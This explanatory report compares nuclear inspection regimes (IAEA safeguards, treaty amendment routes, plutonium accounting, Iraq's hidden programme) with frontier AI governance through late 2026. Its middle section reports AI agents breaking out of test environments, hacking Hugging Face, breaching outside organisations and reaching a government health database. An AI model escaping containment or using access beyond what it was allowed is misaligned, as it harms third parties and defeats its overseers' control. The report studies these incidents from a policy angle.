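# Can a weak international AI agreement grow strong after incidents reveal danger?

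## What an inspection body can do, and how a treaty gains new powers

An international control regime is the set of agreements, bodies and procedures that states use to limit or supervise a dangerous activity. States have built such regimes for nuclear material, chemical weapons, ship safety and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. They have built much less for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most international agreements on frontier AI are voluntary, and no international body has the right to inspect the companies or states that develop the models.

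Some people hope that governments will strengthen weak AI agreements after a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger but causes far less harm than the danger could. Whether this hope is reasonable depends partly on politics and partly on law, namely what an inspection body may do and how it can gain new powers. An inspection body is an organisation that states have authorised to check whether parties keep the rules. The best-known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspection system is called safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on their nuclear material.

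### Correctness and completeness

Most inspection starts from a declaration, which is a party's own report of its relevant facilities, materials or activities. Suppose a treaty obliges states to declare every large AI data centre, and a state that has four declares only three. It reports that each of the three holds 50,000 chips and that none is training a model above an agreed size.

A declaration is incorrect if something in it is false, for example if one of the three declared data centres actually holds 80,000 chips. It is incomplete if it leaves out something the state had to declare, as this one leaves out the fourth data centre. Inspectors who visit the three declared sites can count the chips, read the logs and find every figure accurate, but their report will be nearly worthless because it misses the fourth.

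Inspectors need access to known sites to check that a state's declaration is correct. Checking that it is complete also requires a reason to look at unlisted sites, which usually comes from information outside the declaration. For example, if exporters' records show that they delivered 200,000 chips to the state, but its three declared data centres account for only 150,000, then 50,000 are missing. The gap suggests that the state has hidden something, but inspectors still wouldn't know where to look.

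*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement) the same way. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, comply with the rules. They would also have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. This distinction was already in use in nuclear inspection by September 1991, when the IAEA's member states asked it to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's nuclear inventory, as the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood recounts in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

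### The scale of inspection powers

The table runs from the weakest power to the strongest.

| Power | What information goes in | What finding comes out | Whose consent it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving voluntary reports | Whatever a state or company chooses to send | A summary of what the senders claim | The sender's, every time |
| Receiving compulsory declarations | A report whose contents and deadline the treaty fixes | Whether the report arrived, and whether it agrees with itself and with other states' reports | The state's, when it joins |
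| Visiting declared sites | Records, measurements and samples from listed places | Whether the declaration is correct | The state's, when it joins, and often again for each inspector |
| Visiting undeclared sites | The same, plus trade records, satellite images, intelligence and tips | Whether there are signs that the declaration is incomplete | The state's, when it joins, and in practice again at the gate |
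| Assigning blame | Evidence from a violation or an attack | The name of the party responsible | That of the states that grant the mandate; the accused need only consent to visits on its territory |
| Triggering penalties | A finding of violation | A sanction, or a referral to a body that can impose one | That of the states that vote for the penalty or carry it out |

Moving from voluntary reports to compulsory declarations may add little information at first, but it changes what counts as a breach. Under a voluntary scheme, the imaginary state may mention three of its data centres, or only one, without breaking a rule. Once a treaty obliges it to list them all, hiding the fourth is a violation even if nobody notices for years. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must submit their declarations within 30 days after it takes effect for them. Compulsory reporting can cover accidents as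 well as inventories. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), oblige a state to report without delay any unusual incident in which it loses or may have lost nuclear material. Those rules bind only states that have concluded an agreement containing them.

A right to visit declared sites can be narrower than it sounds. The IAEA's founding statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", but only so far as these concern items under safeguards. Under the IAEA's standard text for NPT agreements, the agency must also obtain the state's consent to each inspector. A state may reject a proposed inspector, but if it does so repeatedly, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. The inspectors report how much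 material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant over a given period, with a margin of error.

What inspectors can reach then depends on who writes the list of sites. The United Kingdom has nuclear weapons, so the NPT does not oblige it to accept safeguards, but it accepts them voluntarily. Its safeguards agreement (UK Government, 2018) lets it draw up its own list of facilities and delete entries at any time for national security reasons. An AI treaty on that model would let the imaginary state remove any data centre it wanted to keep private.

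Visits to undeclared sites let inspectors test whether a state's declaration is complete. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when it considers a state's information inadequate, and the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement for states willing to accept it, gives the agency more information and wider access. Other treaties let one party demand an inspection of a suspected site in another, known as a challenge inspection. None of these powers lets inspectors enter a site by force. When the IAEA's board declared access to two North Korean sites "essential and urgent" in 1993, North Korea refused.

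Refusing inspection does have consequences, because an inspection body can report that it does not know whether a state is complying. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the board can act on a finding that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted to weapons, without proving that any was. In a milder example, a 2025 IAEA document identifies states for which the agency can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion. These states have little or no nuclear material and outdated agreements.

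Governments take part in assigning blame and deciding penalties. In the nuclear system, inspectors gather the evidence, the Director General reports it, and a board of governments decides whether the state has failed to comply. If an inspection body may name the culprit itself, governments no longer make that judgement. States almost always keep control of penalties. The IAEA's board can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, and under the 1960s rules the agency may ask a state to stop building or operating a plant only if the board explicitly decides so. Enforcement is more direct at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has no power to enforce its treaties, as the IMO's *Conventions* explains, but an officer in any port may detain a ship if there are clear grounds to think its condition does not match its safety certificate.

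### The legal routes to new powers

A regime that starts with voluntary reports can move up this scale only if its members change the law or how they interpret it. They can do so in six main ways, which differ in who can block the change and whether it binds a state that rejects it.

Formal amendment usually gives objectors the most protection. The IAEA and the state concerned must both agree to any amendment of their safeguards agreement, so a state can veto new powers over itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an amendment passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against it. Once every state that voted for it has ratified it, it binds all parties, including those that abstained or were absent. In i-law's text of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, the main treaty on ship safety, two-thirds of the parties must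 accept an amendment to the core articles, and it binds only those that accept it.

A new protocol avoids the veto because it leaves the old treaty unchanged. Willing states sign a further agreement, which other states cannot block and are not bound by. Framework conventions grow this way. States first agree on a general treaty with few duties, then add specific duties through later protocols. The Additional Protocol works the same way. The weakness is that the state with the fourth data centre is the least likely to sign.

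Ordinary ratification can also be so slow that amendments never take effect. According to the IMO, states adopted a series of amendments to the 1960 ship-safety convention between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. The 1974 convention therefore introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. Once two-thirds of the governments voting in a committee adopt a change, it takes effect after a waiting period unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The waiting period is normally two years and never less than one. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

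A state that objects to such a change is not bound by it, but other parties then need not honour its ships' certificates on that matter. The tonnage rule would be easy to adapt to AI by using shares of the world's compute instead of shares of its shipping, but the one or two states with the most chips could then block changes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter version for technical changes to its annexes. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change binds all parties. One objection sends the decision to the full conference of parties. This happened after the 2018 nerve-agent poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, England, when a party objected to a recommended change in the list of controlled chemicals, according to the decision that the Government of Canada published as *Modification technique apportée à la partie A du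 tableau 1* (2021). The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections, the treaty's most intrusive power, from this procedure, so members can't change them as quickly as the chemical list.

Adjustment by vote does the most to bind reluctant countries. An adjustment tightens limits already in a treaty, without new ratification. Under *Article 2* of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, the parties can adjust limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the result binds all of them. A later amendment requires majorities among both developing countries and the rest, so either group can block an adjustment. A party that loses the vote can opt out only by leaving the treaty. Because an adjustment can only change existing limits, it could lower an AI treaty's cap on compute but could not create a right to inspect data centres.

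An inspection body can gain powers without new text by reinterpreting its existing agreements. Until 1991 the IAEA in practice checked mainly what states declared. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency's board and general conference of members affirmed in several decisions that the existing agreements already gave it the right and the duty to check that declarations were complete. Rockwood defends this reading from the text, which covers "all" nuclear material, and from the negotiations, where the drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to material the state had reported. No single state can veto a board decision, and on this reading the duty applies to every state with the standard agreement, including any that object to the interpretation.

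Members that expand a treaty's powers by reinterpreting it can also narrow them that way. In 2012 Russia and some other states challenged the IAEA's practice of evaluating a state as a whole instead of facility by facility, and a few also argued that the duty to check completeness came only from the Additional Protocol. The IAEA replied in *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014) that it was working within the existing legal framework. Rockwood calls the challengers' argument disingenuous. She is not a neutral judge, since she had been responsible for the legal side of safeguards at the agency. But it is hard to dispute her warning that, under the narrow reading, a state without the Additional Protocol could stop the IAEA from following up signs of hidden activity.

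Finally, the United Nations Security Council can impose inspections by a binding decision. This is the only way to impose them on a state that has consented to nothing beyond UN membership. In Iraq, Security Council resolutions gave the IAEA more authority than its ordinary agreements provide. A former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, in a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment, argued that some cases require more authority than the standard agreement and the Additional Protocol provide. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision. Two of them are the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, so the council is unlikely to impose inspections on either country.

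### Three meanings of "stronger"

All of these routes widen a regime's legal authority. A regime can also grow stronger by acquiring better technical means, or because its members become more willing to act on what inspectors find. Any of these can change without the others.

An inspection body can sometimes adopt better techniques without new legal authority. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency could begin taking environmental samples and using satellite images under its existing agreements, but it needed new legal authority to see every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste. For AI, inspectors may lack technical methods even where they have legal authority. A treaty could let them into a data centre, but chips look much the same whatever they are computing. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, taps on the cables between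 them and sensors that measure their power use, but they concede that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these devices. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work.

Governments' readiness to act on what inspectors find is harder to write into a treaty. In *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards*, Carlson (2018), a former Australian safeguards official and alternate governor on the IAEA's board, argues that inspections deter cheating only if states expect other governments to enforce the rules after a discovery. In Iran, information about a specific site emerged in 2002, and inspectors then uncovered a complicated secret programme piece by piece. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until the end of 2005, more than three years after that conclusion had, in Carlson's view, become obvious. He attributes the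 delay to politics, mainly the effort to negotiate a settlement with Iran. Better sensors or a wider mandate would probably not have shortened it much.

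## AI agreements before and after the incidents of 2026

Governments began negotiating over frontier AI in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. By the middle of 2026 they had produced several declarations, one treaty and two United Nations initiatives, none of which gave an international body the right to visit a data centre or test a model. Between July and September 2026, companies and governments disclosed a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into real computer systems. Many states then called for stronger international rules, but by late November they had not given any international body the power to inspect.

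### What existed by mid-2026

The table places the main arrangements on the scale of powers that runs from voluntary reports to penalties.

| Arrangement | What it asks of those who join | Where it stands on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025) | Governments state shared concerns and aims | Below the scale: a forum |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul 2024) | Companies publish their own safety rules | Voluntary reports |
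| Network of national AI institutes (2024) | Government testers compare methods and run joint exercises | Voluntary reports, plus tests of models that developers choose to share |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Parties protect human rights when they use AI, and report on how they do it | Compulsory reports, but only on a party's own measures |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Experts write an annual report, and governments meet to discuss AI | Voluntary reports and a forum |
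| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed by China in 2025) | Members coordinate policy and share technology | Below the scale: a forum |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a rule about dangerous models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, and outsiders have no right to check.

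The national institutes examine models, and some do so before release. Nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes in a network in November 2024. The United States, Britain and Japan were among the founders, but China was not. Joining the network does not give an institute the right to examine a model if the developer refuses.

The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It obliges parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and to report to the other parties within two years of joining. Each government may choose how to deal with the risks from private companies. The treaty does not oblige governments to cover national security, and it excludes most research and development. Compulsory reporting makes it stronger than the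 other arrangements, but the reports concern laws and policies, so a party could report in full without disclosing how many chips it has or what its companies are training.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The text passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report that synthesises existing research, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* explains. They therefore depend on what companies and researchers have already made public.

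The Dialogue is weaker than its planners once intended. Under an earlier draft of its terms, governments would have negotiated a declaration on priorities for AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the adopted text replaced this with consultations on "common understandings". The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will not meet again until 2027, in New York. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called the Geneva meeting the first time all UN members had gathered for a dedicated meeting on governing AI.

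The United States resisted even these modest bodies before any of the summer's incidents came to light. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and objected to both bodies as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

The European Union has far stronger powers, but they are regional. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine developers that break the rules. It could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026. The rules apply mainly to models offered in the EU, and the Act excludes military and national-security uses. The Commission can therefore put pressure on an American or Chinese company that wants European customers, but it cannot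 check what foreign governments are doing or whether they are keeping an agreement.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

The best-known incident began during a test at OpenAI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), in July a swarm of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published in late August, states that the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

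Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

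An international body could have done little about these incidents, whatever they prove about the wider danger of AI. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before the developer traced it to its own agents. No international agreement set a deadline for reporting any of the breaches or gave an outside body the right to see the companies' records. No duty like the one to report lost nuclear material applies to a company that loses control of an AI agent.

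The UN panel reacted quickly. It published an account of the Hugging Face attack about two months later, as the General Assembly opened in September, so governments meeting in New York had a common description of what had happened. But the panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it could have added little if the companies involved had kept quiet.

### Calls for a new body, and who made them

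The European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries issued a joint statement on 22 September. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the Netherlands were among those who signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories wanted companies to submit to mandatory testing before releasing a model, and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

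A body that verifies compliance would need at least the power to visit declared sites, and probably undeclared ones too. But the signatories only asked UN members to "consider" creating one. The statement did not bind even the governments that signed it, though any of them could have promised to make testing mandatory at home.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the signatories were mostly asking for inspections of other countries' companies. The signatories have some leverage. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But the statement set no conditions on access to chips, machines or markets.

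Some governments that did not sign still support international rules. France's foreign minister called for an international framework the next day, and British prime minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But the United States did not sign because it openly opposes such rules. On the day of the statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. He added that his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

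### The Security Council, and the American and Chinese positions

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It had discussed AI more generally in 2023 and 2024. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject falls within the council's mandate because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The argument matters legally because the council could order inspections on a subject within its mandate. But the meeting was only a briefing, and the United States could veto any such order.

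Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made clear that his government would oppose one. He argued that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause development or create new global governance structures, and that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He wanted each government to build its own expertise, with international cooperation limited to sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). On the scale of powers, his position would allow nothing above voluntary reports.

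China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and said that technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using a technological monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony", an apparent reference to the United States. Chinese authorities had released a new version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, according to Zhang (2026), *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

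China's position is more favourable to international rules, but nothing in Fu's reported proposals would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory or data centre. China also risks little by supporting global governance as long as the United States can be relied on to block it. A proposal that both countries accept a specific duty, such as declaring their largest data centres, would be a better test of China's support.

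The heads of two American companies asked the council for stronger arrangements than their own government would accept. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems for evaluation and verification, and agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.

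A reporting duty is of little use without the definition Bengio requested. If an agent enters a stranger's server during a test and is shut down within minutes, one company might report a serious incident while another treats it as a fault in the test. An international register built on such reports would measure the companies' candour more than the danger of their models.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

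The United States opposes global governance but has still made a bilateral deal with China. After Trump hosted Chinese president Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American fact sheet called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

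The dialogue is a forum, and the channel could become more useful than that because it gives each side a way to warn the other quickly. But it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model that was attacking American hospitals, Beijing would know whom to call. But unless the two governments have agreed that such an event must be reported, Beijing could wait, and Washington could not accuse it of a breach.

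US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could help build the technical methods that inspectors would one day need. Two countries that test models in the same way can at least compare results, though each would still decide what to share.

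Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise covers much more. China's summary of the meeting pledged greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither side announced a major breakthrough.

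These accounts mention no way of checking the military promise, and checking it would be unusually hard. The same targeting software can wait for an officer's approval or proceed without it, and a visiting inspector would see only the setting in use that day. The promise may still have value as a shared standard, but it gives neither country new information about the other.

Rivalry over chips also limits what the dialogue can do. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that a technological lead for American laboratories was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view has a reason to refuse any agreement that would slow its own companies, even one that would also slow China's.

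### Self-regulation in the United States

In the United States, the Trump administration relied on promises. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like an inspector, an external auditor comes from outside the company and examines its records, but the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

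On 9 October Trump's newly launched AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). It is unclear whether this instruction has legal force. If it does, it would come closer to a new duty than any of the international responses. It would also give the US government specific information to share with China through its channel, but would not require the government to share it.

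### How Britain lost and regained early access

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release, so it has had better access to frontier AI than any international body. The institute relies on developers being willing to share their models, and in late September 2026 the White House asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to stop doing so.

The administration's reason was that the developers are American and the United States should check their systems first, and the companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The company gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg's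 account in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The administration reversed its decision within a few weeks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

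The episode is a good test of what an evaluator can do without treaty rights. The institute had government money, technical skill and good relations with the companies, yet it lost access because of a request from Washington. It needed the consent of both the developer and the developer's government, and either could withdraw consent without breaking a rule. Britain has long had the same freedom as an inspected country, since it can withdraw its own facilities from nuclear inspection.

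A treaty right would not have guaranteed access, as North Korea's refusal in 1993 shows. The main difference is that a state that keeps turning away IAEA inspectors has to answer to the agency's board. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the British institute had no board to complain to, and other governments had no agreed way to interpret the refusal.

Britain got its access back quickly and without a treaty, even from an administration hostile to global governance, which gives some reason for hope. Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. An ally with a skilled testing institute can evidently bargain for access, perhaps because its findings are useful to the Americans too. But this is a poor model for a regime that includes China, because the United States was reluctant to let even a close ally test its models first and would presumably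 be far more reluctant to admit inspectors from a body in which its main rival had a vote.

### Scientists, the Secretary-General and a divided vote

On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of advanced cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and wanted frontier models to start out disconnected from outside networks and under independent oversight.

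This proposal is narrower than the 21-country statement and responds more directly to the summer's incidents. A registry needs a duty to report, which is low on the scale and which Altman, Amodei and Bengio had all requested in some form. Containment standards are more demanding, because someone has to visit a supposedly disconnected computer to check that it is disconnected. The letter itself has no legal effect.

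European officials seem to disagree about whether new institutions are necessary. A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had signed the September statement, which raised the possibility of a new international body. The two positions are compatible if Virkkunen meant only risks within the EU, but the Hugging Face attack involved an American developer's agents, and European rules cannot cover every such test.

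At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to establish a multilateral framework by the following year, backed by independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reports. A Secretary-General can propose such a framework and put it on the agenda, but only states can give it authority. They may be slow to do so. UN discussions on a related subject, the regulation of AI-based weapons, had just been postponed to 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

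Later in November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites this count from the UN's press release; the Russian news agency TASS reported 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and China, India and Brazil voted for it. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

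The draft backs the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI and its use in development. It also supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created by consensus in 2025. It would strengthen the two forums politically without giving either new powers.

The vote, 79 for and 57 against, is a poor measure of support for international control of AI. Norway, whose prime minister headed the list of signatories in September, voted against the draft. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The EU complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Among the draft's supporters, Cuba argued that developing countries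 needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules.

Many of the governments most interested in verification opposed a text that China supported, and China had stayed away from theirs. Part of the dispute is about who will control the process and who will share in the technology, and better evidence of danger may not settle that part. A stronger regime would probably have to offer developing countries benefits such as access to AI or help testing it, as well as protection from its risks.

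The next opportunity for leaders to discuss AI was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Their unresolved issues included import duties and the future of their tariff truce, which might leave little time for AI. Britain was due to take over the G20 presidency after the summit, and Burnham had said that AI would be its main focus. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. That goal did not by itself require any state to accept inspectors.

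## How nuclear inspections grew from 1957 to the present

The IAEA had few powers when it opened in 1957, and states took forty years to agree on a text that let inspectors routinely look for hidden nuclear work. Some of the agency's authority came from a treaty that states negotiated before it had found anyone cheating. Much of the rest followed the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had concealed a weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited the country.

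### A narrow start

The agency grew out of a 1953 proposal by US president Dwight Eisenhower that countries should share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Its founders expected it to supply nuclear material, and its Statute let it inspect what it had supplied, or what states asked it to inspect, for example because a seller had made inspection a condition of sale. It had no right to inspect a reactor that a country had built with its own uranium and engineers.

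Inspectors had little to do at first, even under their limited mandate, because most suppliers sold directly to their customers rather than through the agency. The agency's first safeguards, in 1959, covered three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Its first general rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. The board extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964 and rewrote them in 1965. It added plants that separate plutonium from used fuel in 1966 and plants that make fuel in 1968. The Soviet Union had opposed the early rules but changed its position in 1963, and from then on both superpowers wanted stronger inspection of other countries.

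The rules of the 1960s still covered only the items listed in each agreement. A state could submit an imported reactor to inspection and build an unlisted one beside it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements of this kind today.

The NPT required much more of states without nuclear weapons. In 1970 and 1971, a committee open to all IAEA members wrote the standard agreement for those states, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether the state bought or produced it.

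When the agency became responsible for a state's entire stock of nuclear material, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan made sure that its inspectors' access was narrowed. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and leak commercial secrets while companies in the nuclear-weapon states went largely uninspected. Under the standard agreement, inspectors on routine visits therefore go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, and the agreement limits the number of days they may spend there.

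### How inspectors account for plutonium

Inspections under the standard agreement are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for governments to respond. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. Critics have long thought this too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg.

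The agency also sets a target for how quickly it should detect a loss, based on how much work the material would need before a state could use it in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
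| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors work much like auditors. A plant's operator records every movement of nuclear material, and the state reports the totals. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, then count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened or moved something.

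Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should hold 510 kg. If inspectors find 502 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity. Whether this is alarming depends on how accurate the measurements are. With a typical error of 2 kg, a gap of 8 kg is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The method works less well in large plants that handle plutonium in liquid or powder form. A big reprocessing plant may separate 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard, so an annual balance could not reveal the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb. Inspectors have to supplement the annual balance with cameras and much more frequent measurements.

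The time targets are also weak because a state that already has plutonium metal could shape it into bomb parts in a week or two, so a monthly inspection might discover the theft only after the bomb was built. Inspections of this material may do more to deter a state, which knows it would be caught, than to warn others in time to stop it.

But the biggest problem is that the records may be incomplete. If a secret mine supplies a secret enrichment plant, inspectors checking the records will find nothing missing, because the uranium was never entered.

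### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq had a standard NPT agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They counted the fuel for its research reactors and found none missing. They also checked that the declared reactors were not producing undeclared plutonium, as the agency routinely did at such sites, according to Rockwood. They did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

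After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been trying for years to enrich uranium for a bomb. Much of the effort went into electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. Iraq was also developing gas centrifuges, the more modern method, and worked on the weapon itself at a separate site. Its scientists had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, the same centre the inspectors had been visiting.

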